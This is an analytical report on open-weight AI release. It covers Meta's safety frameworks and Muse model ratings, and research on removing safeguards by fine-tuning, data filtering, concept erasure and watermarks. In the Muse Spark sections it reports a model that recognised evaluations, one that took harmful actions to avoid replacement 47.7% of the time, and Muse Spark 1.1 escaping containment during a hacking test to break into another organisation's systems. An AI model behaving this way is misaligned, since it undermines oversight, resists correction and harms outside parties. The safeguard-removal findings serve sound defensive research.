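With image understanding, any harm comes from what the user learns. In the April 2024 interview, Patel asked Zuckerberg to imagine showing a model a Petri dish and having it explain why a smallpox sample had not grown and what to change. Patel thought models at the time were very far from this and compared them to a Google search.

Someone with little laboratory experience may not know which features of a failed experiment matter, and so can't describe the failure well enough to get good advice. A photograph includes the details they would have left out. Textbooks and papers offer plenty of written instructions, but an experienced colleague can look at the dish itself. A model that can troubleshoot from photographs would partly replace that colleague.

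The Virology Capabilities Test measures something close to this. Virologists developed and reviewed its practical questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The test has 279 questions, and 172 require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on the language model Beam. A model that cannot process images can therefore attempt only 107 questions, or 38% of the test.

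Beam's developers used only those 107 questions, which are hard even for human experts, who got 21.1% of them right. The report ranks Beam among the best models on this kind of knowledge. It also describes a similar test about human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

Beam's result shows that developers can measure some worrying biological knowledge with text questions alone. It does not show that Beam could guide someone through making a weapon. According to the report, the virology test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish, and a result on the text questions does not apply to the whole test.

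Such scores also can't show how much image input adds. The questions with images differ from those without, so even a developer that ran both parts could not attribute the difference in scores to the images. A better experiment would be to ask a model the same questions twice, once with the image and once with a beginner's written description of it. Close scores would suggest that withholding the image encoder would achieve little, while a much higher score with the image would suggest that the encoder accounts for much of the model's usefulness to an amateur.

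Video input could add more risk than still images, because some laboratory mistakes lie in how a person carries out a step and leave no visible trace in the dish. A model given live video could identify these mistakes as they happened. But a user could get some of the same help by photographing each step and asking about it, so video may add only modestly more than a series of still images.

Even if image input matters a great deal, withholding the encoder is a weak protection when the language model is public, because outsiders can attach another encoder. The dangerous part of Patel's example is the knowledge of virology, which is in the language model. The encoder alone contains no knowledge of smallpox, and it is useful to students, doctors and blind people.

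### Does counting modalities measure danger?

Zuckerberg's remark suggests a simple rule, which is to publish models that handle text and hold back those that produce images or video. Two cases show how well such a rule would match the actual danger.

A rule about modalities would let a developer publish, without further review, a text-only model that is very good at finding security holes in software. Because software is text, the model could do damage without any other modality. Zuckerberg himself described this danger to Patel. He compared a very intelligent AI to a hacker who travels back a year or two in time, already knowing which holes people will discover, and who can break into almost any system.

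Zuckerberg argued for publishing it anyway. He thought widely available AI would help defenders, and that attackers with a weaker AI would succeed less often against systems protected by a stronger one. That is reasonable for software, because its owners can fix a hole quickly once they know about it. Patel asked what would happen if biological weapons did not work that way, and Zuckerberg said, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." Whoever is right, the argument depends on how well people can defend themselves, not on whether the model handles text, images or video. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 even though it could produce only text.

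An image generator that cannot draw a recognisable face even after fine-tuning adds an output modality but hardly any danger, so the rule would block it needlessly. But a generator can do harm without being very good. Hawkins and colleagues compared the adapted versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai. The Stable Diffusion family dates from 2022, while the first Flux models came out in August 2024, with better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning.

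| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted versions examined | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Versions that depict a real person | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Downloads of those versions | 759,049 | 721,705 |

The Flux versions reached nearly as many downloads in about five months as the Stable Diffusion versions had in about two years. The number of new Celebrity models on the site also jumped the month Flux came out. The timing alone doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump, and the download comparison is rough because the Stable Diffusion family includes newer models too. Still, differences in quality between models of the same modality seem to matter a great deal, and a rule based on modality ignores them.

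The older family's 759,049 downloads matter just as much. By 2024 Stable Diffusion was well behind the best generators, but people were still adapting it to depict real women. This kind of harm depends on whether someone can adapt the model to make a believable picture of a particular person. A developer that tests only the unmodified model would miss this. But because Stable Diffusion is already public, a new generator of the same quality would probably add little to what people can do.

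The risk also depends on how modalities combine, which a count of them misses. Grok's feature needed both image input and image output, because users supplied a photograph of a real person and the model altered it. A generator that accepts only text usually needs fine-tuning before it can depict someone who is not famous. An open-weight model that edits photographs is therefore more dangerous to private individuals than one that generates images only from text. A ban on image output would treat the two models as equally bad.

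The rule makes some sense. Generated pictures, video and speech can pass for recordings, so people can use them to fake evidence of a real person doing something they never did, which is rarely possible with text. Each modality also brings its own kind of abuse, as the jump from 13 abuse videos to 3,443 shows. And a developer knows before training what a model will take in and produce, but may not learn how well it can hack until the model is finished.

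A model's modalities are therefore a good guide to which tests it needs. If it generates images, the developer should test whether a fine-tuned copy can convincingly depict a private person. If it accepts images, the developer should test how much showing it images helps a beginner who is stuck on a laboratory problem. Developers should test every model for hacking skill and knowledge of virology, because a model can have both without handling images.

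## How do safety frameworks decide whether weights may be released?

After testing a model, a developer still has to decide how much danger is too much to release it. Some developers set this limit in advance in a safety framework, a published set of rules that links measured dangers to decisions on development and release. Zuckerberg did not offer to write one when Patel raised the idea in April 2024. A month later, Meta signed industry pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and in February 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025). The company has since rewritten the rules at least once and renamed them twice.

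Under these rules, Meta rates a model together with a plan for releasing it. The same model can therefore pass if Meta runs it as a chatbot on its own servers but fail if Meta lets people download the weights.

### From a catastrophe to a decision

The procedure is easiest to follow in the April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta starts with outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to the model.

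An outcome goes on Meta's list only if it is plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. One outcome on the list is the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, then describe how the outcome could happen. In one threat scenario, a small group without much training learns enough to carry out complicated laboratory work. The staff also list what a model would have to contribute, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and the ability to explain technical material to a beginner.

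Next, Meta tests the model for those abilities, usually in a version without safeguards. It begins with quick tests that can rule a danger out and moves on to slower, more realistic ones only if the model does well. In the published test for hacking, the model gets ten attempts at each of a set of short, self-contained puzzles. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta gives it the lowest risk rating and runs no further hacking tests. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk and cannot release it as planned before finishing the harder tests. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

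Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to assign one of three ratings.

| Rating before safeguards | What it means | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario while Meta is still developing it, or would be essential to one in a way that Meta cannot prevent under the planned release | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable; release only after safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
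| High | The model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario once released | Release only after safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute | Nothing further under the framework before release |

If the rating is high or critical, Meta adds safeguards and tries to break them. It then estimates the residual risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of a passing score on a test called BioTIER. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of tricks to get round its safeguards.

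A 40% refusal rate is not much of a barrier, because someone whose trick fails can try again unless something else, such as an account ban, stops them. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier releases.

Finally, one of the two executives either approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards. No rating permanently rules out release.

### What changes when the weights are public

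Meta applies the same standards to open weights, API access and closed products, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). But the standards are harder to meet for an open-weight model, because Meta has to plan for a more capable attacker.

Testers assume that attackers can only send prompts to a model that will stay on Meta's servers, but if Meta may publish the weights, they must also consider attackers who train the model further. Meta therefore commits to training such a model further in the dangerous subject, to estimate how capable anyone could make it. The same rule covers a hosted model that customers may fine-tune, which is sensible because those customers can also change how the model behaves.

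Meta can also count fewer safeguards if it publishes the weights, because filters, identity checks and monitoring run on its own servers. Only the model's training to refuse harmful requests is released with the weights.

An open-weight model can pass a safety framework if it remains too weak in the dangerous subjects to need safeguards even after hostile fine-tuning, or if it has safeguards that users cannot easily remove. The second condition is much harder to demonstrate.

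Meta does not specify whether a model must still reach 80% on BioTIER after somebody has fine-tuned it. If it must, few open-weight models will qualify through refusals, because a hostile user would fine-tune the model to remove them. Otherwise, people can infer little from the score about a model they can download.

The critical rating also depends partly on how Meta plans to release a model, because its definition requires that Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". The same model might therefore be rated critical if Meta plans to publish its weights but not if Meta plans to offer it through an API. That makes sense as a rule about release, but it is strange for a rating that also restricts development, because the model in the laboratory is equally dangerous under either plan.

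Withholding weights protects least against loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Meta thinks this could be about equally likely however it deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. By contrast, it expects chemical, biological and hacking disasters to come mainly from outsiders misusing a model they can access.

### What Meta changed between 2025 and 2026

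| | *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Label for critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Label for high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Label for the lowest rating | Release | Deploy |
| Who decides on release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
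| What Meta publishes | Model cards and research papers | A safety report for each frontier model it releases |

The labels in Meta's framework exaggerate how much it loosened its rules between 2025 and 2026. "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and the word "stop" disappeared. But under the 2025 text, Meta already had to add safeguards to a high-risk model until the risk fell to moderate, and could then release it. Under the 2026 text, Meta still may not continue developing a critical-risk model until it has safeguards that work.

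Meta also made the higher ratings easier to reach. In 2025 a model was rated critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor. Since 2026 the main test for both higher ratings has been whether the model could "substantially contribute", which means being a material factor. The target in the hacking scenario also changed in 2026, from a fully patched company network with the best available protection to a network with defences typical of its kind, which a model will be able to break into much sooner.

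Meta also changed the meaning of "net new". In 2025 it compared an outcome with what people could do using existing tools, which by then included other companies' AI models. In 2026 it excluded general-purpose AI from those tools, so Meta can no longer leave an outcome off its list on the ground that a rival's model already makes it possible. But Meta also measures danger with uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the new model and a comparison group attempts it without. By Meta's definition, the comparison group may use existing AI models. These studies therefore measure only marginal risk, and the measured uplift will shrink every time another company publishes a stronger model.

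In the 2025 version of its framework, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The matching passage in the 2026 version drops that commitment, though it still praises openness and lists model weights among the things Meta may share. The change is consistent with the pause in open releases that Zuckerberg acknowledged in August.

(The 2025 rules also exist as a version 1.1. It has the same date as the original and describes itself as the first iteration, and Meta's own change log lists no other version before April 2026, so the differences were probably minor.)

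By October 2026 Meta was using a third name for its framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) uses this name but does not explain how the rules differ from April's. Zuckerberg had promised in August that Meta's independent directors would approve the rules, but the announcement does not mention whether they had.

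### Where images and video come in

Meta's ratings don't depend on whether a model handles text, images or video. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions of its framework, Meta notes at the planning stage which modalities a new model will support and uses this, among other things, to choose similar models for comparison. In 2026 Meta added a rule that it should publish a new safety report if it gives an existing model a new input or output, such as vision, speech or the control of robots, and this materially increases one of the listed dangers.

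Image generation, Zuckerberg's example in 2024, therefore falls almost entirely outside the framework. Fake intimate pictures do severe harm, but to one person at a time, so they do not fit Meta's definition of a catastrophe. Meta handles such harms through other internal processes, which it does not describe in the framework. An image generator might not count as "Frontier AI" either, since Meta uses that term for highly capable general-purpose models. Meta notes that its final decisions may take other factors into account, so it could still withhold an image generator. But the framework would not require it to, and outsiders could not use the framework to predict the decision.

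Fraud is a partial exception. One of Meta's cybersecurity scenarios involves AI running scams on a very large scale, and Meta lists impersonation among the methods. A model that copies faces or voices could help with such scams, although Meta's examples of the abilities required are moving money and running tens of thousands of fake accounts.

Image input gets somewhat more attention in practice. Meta's biological tests include laboratory troubleshooting and the Virology Capabilities Test, in which most questions require an image. Skill at reading images can raise a model's risk rating, but only by raising its score on such tests.

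### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Meta applied the new rules to Muse Spark, a multimodal model that it put into its Meta AI assistant in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model's chemical and biological risk before safeguards as high. Meta could not rule out that the model would help somebody build a weapon, which was enough for a high rating under its rules, although it had not shown that the model would do so. On the virology test, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and slightly above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%).

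Meta then added three kinds of safeguard. Muse Spark refuses dangerous requests, other systems detect and deter users who persist, and Meta monitors behaviour over longer periods to identify potential attackers. With these safeguards, Meta rated the residual risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. On BioTIER, Muse Spark refused 98% of requests, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4.

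Two of those three safeguards exist only while Meta hosts the model. The refusal score may not apply to downloaded weights, because Meta measured it on the complete system in Meta AI, which can include filters outside the model. If Meta had published the weights that April, it would have had to rely on the model's refusals, which users could try to remove with further training. Under Meta's own rules, the high rating would probably have remained, and Meta would have had to keep the weights private.

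There is still a case for releasing Muse Spark's weights, based on marginal risk. Meta also tested how well Muse Spark and three unnamed open models help with the obstacles that tend to stop real attackers. The best of the three open models scored higher than Muse Spark on biological obstacles (56.3 against 50.0) and equalled it on the practical side of carrying out an attack (92.0 each). Muse Spark scored higher on chemical obstacles (66.7 against 53.3). If these scores are a fair guide, releasing the weights would have added little to the biological help already available for download, and perhaps something to the chemical help.

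Muse Spark's hacking ability was "moderate or lower" even without safeguards. It completed none of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports the same weakness. The model solved four of the six hardest short challenges at least once but did not reliably combine individual steps into a longer attack.

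That changed with the next version. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) rates that version as high risk for both hacking and chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and "moderate or lower" for both afterwards. A rating can go out of date within three months, so a developer that publishes the weights of every new version has to rate each one again and get the rating right by the day of release.

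Using more computation to answer a question does not always change a model's rating. Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work on a question together, kept the ordinary model's ratings, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

Two other results from the April report show how much the outcome depends on the tests and on where Meta sets the limits. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being evaluated more often than any model the group had previously examined. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than elsewhere. Meta investigated and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. It conceded that it could not rule out a model clever enough to make the whole evaluation look credible when it was not.

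The other result comes from a test of whether a model will take harmful actions to reach its goals or avoid replacement. Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In its framework, Meta gives 50% as an example of an acceptable maximum for models with certain abilities, so Muse Spark would narrowly pass. Meta published that limit in the same month as the score, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the limit before it knew the result.

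### The models Meta did publish

In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that takes text and images as input and produces only text. According to Meta's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the framework did not strictly apply because Glimmer is less capable than Muse Spark and so is not "Frontier AI". Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it "moderate or lower" for all three dangers.

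The exemption could let dangerous models escape the framework. A model counts as Frontier AI if it is likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, such as Muse Spark. But nobody knows how much less advanced than Muse Spark a model can be and still be dangerous, so a slightly weaker model could also deserve a high rating and yet be exempt. Meta dealt with this for chemical and biological risk by testing Glimmer directly. Glimmer scored 37.0% on the virology test, well below Muse Spark.

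Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark, a stronger model that had the lowest rating for both, instead of testing Glimmer against its thresholds. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because Muse Spark's ratings applied to a model inside Meta AI, where users cannot fine-tune it. For open weights, the framework also requires Meta to measure hacking ability after fine-tuning. The model card does not mention any test of a copy that Meta had fine-tuned for harm in hacking or biology.

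Meta's argument for Glimmer was again partly about marginal risk. Glimmer scored lower than Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, on all six chemical and biological tests that Meta reported, so Meta thought it unlikely to "materially enable new threats". Meta had already argued this way under its 2025 rules, when it compared an open-weight coding model with other open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Such comparisons are a sensible way to decide about one model, but they depart from the 2026 framework's principle that general-purpose AI does not count among the existing tools.

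Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta had rated its predecessor high for both hacking and chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Unless Meta removed some dangerous abilities from the open model, it probably also rated high before safeguards. In that case, the April rules allowed Meta to publish it only with strong evidence that its safeguards would withstand people who can fine-tune it. On the day of the release, PyTorch provided tools for fine-tuning it.

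Meta said in the announcement that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and that it had received extra safety training because its weights would be public. The announcement gives no risk rating, before or after safeguards. It also does not disclose whether Meta fine-tuned a copy to be harmful to see what an attacker could recover, which is the most important thing to know about an open-weight model this strong. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

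| Model | How Meta released it | Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | After safeguards | Hacking risk before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Hosted | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | Hosted | High | Moderate or lower | High |
| Muse Glimmer (August) | Open weights | Moderate or lower | No separate rating | Moderate or lower (inferred) |
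| Muse Spark Open (October) | Open weights | Not in the announcement | "Met the thresholds" | Not in the announcement |

Several explanations are possible. Meta may have found that hostile fine-tuning restores little of the dangerous ability, perhaps because it had filtered the training data. It may have decided that other open models already offer as much help. Or the renamed framework may have easier thresholds to meet. These explanations would justify the release to very different degrees, and the announcement gives no way to choose between them.

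The delay of the full report matters more for Muse Spark Open than for a hosted model, because Meta can no longer withdraw Muse Spark Open if critics find a mistake in the report. The April framework allows some delay, since it calls for a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment".

Meta was less open with its strongest model. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder through its API and its coding tool, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that the company wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance. Security could well refer to the dangers in the framework, but the framework has no rule against publishing a model because it performs well. Meta therefore published one model and withheld a stronger one within three days,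 at least partly for reasons outside its safety rules.

### Who checks the ratings

A framework like Meta's depends on the developer to grade its own model honestly. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer oversees testing and safeguards, helps assign the rating, and approves the release. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who might object, works under the Chief AI Officer. Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate". Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but those reports go to the same two executives and Meta's governance team.

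Other developers face the same criticism. Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models, already assumes that several of them could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The harder decision for Anthropic is whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants, develop new tests with third parties, and arrange independent risk assessments. Independent assessment would matter even more before an open release, because the weights cannot be recalled if the rating is wrong.

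Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argued more broadly in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that existing governance frameworks are not equipped for open weights, because nobody can recall a published model and users can bypass its safeguards. They also objected to treating openness as a choice between two options. Meta's 2026 framework meets some of this criticism by distinguishing five kinds of deployment, from internal use to open release, and requiring tests with fine-tuning before weights are released. But its only safety gate is still before publication, and it has no procedure for cases where Meta learns afterwards that an open model deserved a higher rating. Meta would have to update its report promptly, which would warn people but not remove the danger.

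In its framework, Meta concedes that testing AI is a "nascent science" and that it cannot claim to have foreseen every threat. It argues that publishing weights helps, because outside researchers can inspect the model and improve everyone's tests. Researchers can indeed do this without relying on Meta's word, but what they learn can only help with decisions about later models.

Testing can itself be dangerous. Meta removes a model's safeguards to test the limits of its abilities. In August 2026, it disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet during a hacking test and broken into another organisation's systems. Meta attributed the escape to a misconfiguration. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Zuckerberg to question how Meta contained the model and how it authorises tests with weaker safeguards. Meta's April framework set no threshold for AI systems escaping containment,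 which was one of several dangers Meta considered too poorly understood to have one. Muse Spark 1.1 had the lowest rating for loss of control at the time of the escape.

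## Can safeguards survive the release of the weights?

Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had to consider which harms it would be unable to mitigate. For an open-weight model, that depends on which safeguards still work on somebody else's computer. Some safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the provider's servers. Others are trained into the model, mainly the refusal of harmful requests. A developer can also leave out a dangerous ability, either by never training the model to have it or by not publishing the component that provides it.

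### Filters and refusals

A developer can publish its filters along with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that published filters still help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users, and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own protections.

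A model learns most of what it knows early in training, and the developer later teaches it to refuse harmful requests, so further training can undo the refusals and leave the knowledge intact. This can even happen by accident when somebody fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

Some developers now plan for safeguards to fail after the weights are released. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) says that refusals cannot be "treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release. Before the company published its Inkling models, it fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and tested what they could do. The copies were about as capable in dangerous subjects as other open-weight models, so the company released Inkling. It based that decision on the models' limited capabilities, not their refusals, and expects to need a different approach as its models get closer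 to the frontier.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning harder to remove by further training. They often measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. One reason is that a defence can withstand the attacks its inventors tried but fail against slightly different ones. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models against nine kinds of tampering, varying the settings of each attack, and found that current tamper-resistance defences largely failed.

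The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. But one skilled team can remove them and share the altered model, which everyone else can then download.

### Leaving knowledge out of a language model

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a subject by data filtering, or removing documents on that subject before training begins. If this works, an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes good training material.

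In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology related to weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. To filter the text, a program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and keeps those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judges whether each remaining document concerns the dangerous subject. Because the word search takes so little computation, the whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

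The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about the removed subject that were not multiple-choice, they did no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about that subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the defences added after training.

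The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get. The harmless text they used as a stand-in came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would also require expert knowledge. Their argument is reasonable for amateurs, who presumably lack that knowledge, but a government's weapons programme could assemble the text itself.

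Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about the removed subject well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, could block this. But no combination of defences tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a problem whose solution is scattered across many papers. Experts search such literature better than beginners. A model that knows the subject might also search better than one that does not, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

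Filtering pretraining data has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which cut a model's margin above chance on a test of harmful abilities by a third. But Casper and colleagues report that filtering did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that removing an entire field of science works better than removing a niche topic, and that filtering does not reliably stop behaviour such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to help with virology but not to be abusive.

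Hacking may be the hardest case, because finding a security hole takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic warns that some abilities might be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly. A strong model might also deduce some of the missing information.

The developer of a multimodal model has more to filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only on text, but a model that also trains on images could learn the same biology from diagrams and scanned pages.

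### Suppressing or isolating knowledge during training

Two methods from 2026 go beyond filtering the training data, and both act during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps.

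The researchers then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to fine-tune the model on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Method | Tokens needed, model with 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
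| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

(Unlearning means trying to delete knowledge from a finished model.)

Suppression worked much better in the larger model, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are far larger. It did only limited damage to the model's general abilities, though somewhat more to its ability in biology, which overlaps with medicine. But an attacker would not need long to find 2.09 million tokens of text, which is only about as much as twenty novels.

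Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens, roughly one novel, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well a model predicts medical prose, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it could answer specialist questions. A model may learn a field's style and vocabulary long before it learns the facts. Answering specialist questions seems closer to what an attacker needs, but the gap between the two results is a reason not to rely on either number alone.

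The other method keeps dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject, including virology and cybersecurity. During training, text about virology mostly changed the virology neurons. When the researchers deleted a group, the model lost the subject almost as completely as if it had never trained on it, and it resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model.

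A developer could use this method to make a partial release by subject. It could host the complete model for vetted biologists and publish the weights without the virology neurons, much as it might publish a multimodal model without its image decoder. The researchers tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed practical tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any Claude model. Larger models fell further behind a complete model of their own size, but they were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, so they could give an attacker more help.

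### Leaving pictures out of an image generator

Filtering has worked much less well for image generators. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the images that a classifier had rated most explicit, but researchers later showed that the model could still produce sexual pictures, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

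Removing known abuse images from the training data is necessary but not enough, because a generator can combine things it has learned separately. Child-safety groups therefore recommend that developers also remove pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing images of children from training data would work as a safeguard. They compared more than 20 automatic ways to detect children in a dataset, and the best found 94% of them. At that rate, millions of pictures of children would remain in a dataset of billions. They then trained generators on filtered data and, for legal and ethical reasons, used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse imagery.

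Filtering made such a picture harder to get, but a 95% chance of success still took at most 12 attempts. After fine-tuning, the filtered generators needed at most one more attempt than unfiltered ones, though the children in their images looked about three years older. Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers fine-tuned a generator to depict one particular child.

Even a perfect filter would not have solved the problem. To simulate one, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the training data could not have included it. The model could not generate the character from any description they tried. After they fine-tuned the model, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models".

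Biology may be different because it consists of many separate facts, while an image generator that can already depict light, bodies and clothing needs only some examples to learn a new subject. Example pictures are also easier to find than expert instructions for making a weapon.

Developers can instead train a finished generator to stop drawing something, a method called concept erasure. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that this mostly breaks the link between a word and a picture without removing the ability to draw the picture. *VisualErase* (2026) describes an attack that recovered erased subjects without using words.

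Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that erased subjects can return even when people fine-tune a generator for an unrelated purpose. They traced part of the problem to components that ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave alone and that drift back towards their original behaviour. Their method keeps the erasure out of those components, and they report that the erasure lasts longer. But they designed the method for users who are not trying to recover the erased subject, so their result is not good evidence about users who are.

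Erasure can't prevent most fake pictures of private people anyway, because the generator usually learns the victim's likeness only when a user adds it.

These experiments all used still images. A video generator probably has the same weakness, because it can also combine subjects and learn new ones through fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning might take more data and computing power.

Leaving out the image generator, as Meta did when it published Chameleon without image output, is a stronger protection because an attacker has to build or attach a substitute. A developer could also run part of a model on the user's device and keep the rest on its own server. Casper and colleagues say that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and that nobody understands well how much of a large model a developer would have to hide. Image generators would also run slowly this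 way because they would have to contact the server at every step of making a picture.

### Watermarks in open generators

A watermark, a hidden signal that marks a picture as AI-made, is harder to skip if the developer trains the image decoder to include it in every picture. The best-known method, Stable Signature, fine-tunes the decoder so that a detector can read a fixed string of bits from any picture the decoder produces, as the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) explains.

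Such watermarks survive ordinary editing fairly well. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), a detector read an average of 94.4% of the watermark's bits correctly across various alterations to the pictures, compared with about half for guessing. But this result covers only changes to the pictures, and someone with the weights can also change the decoder.

The closest figures for altered weights come from text. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a watermark trained into a language model's weights. With the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text, it still recognised 70% of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but only 37% after 1,500. The figures for the best earlier methods were 48% and 23%. A watermark in an image decoder might survive better or worse, but the text result shows how quickly fine-tuning can weaken one.

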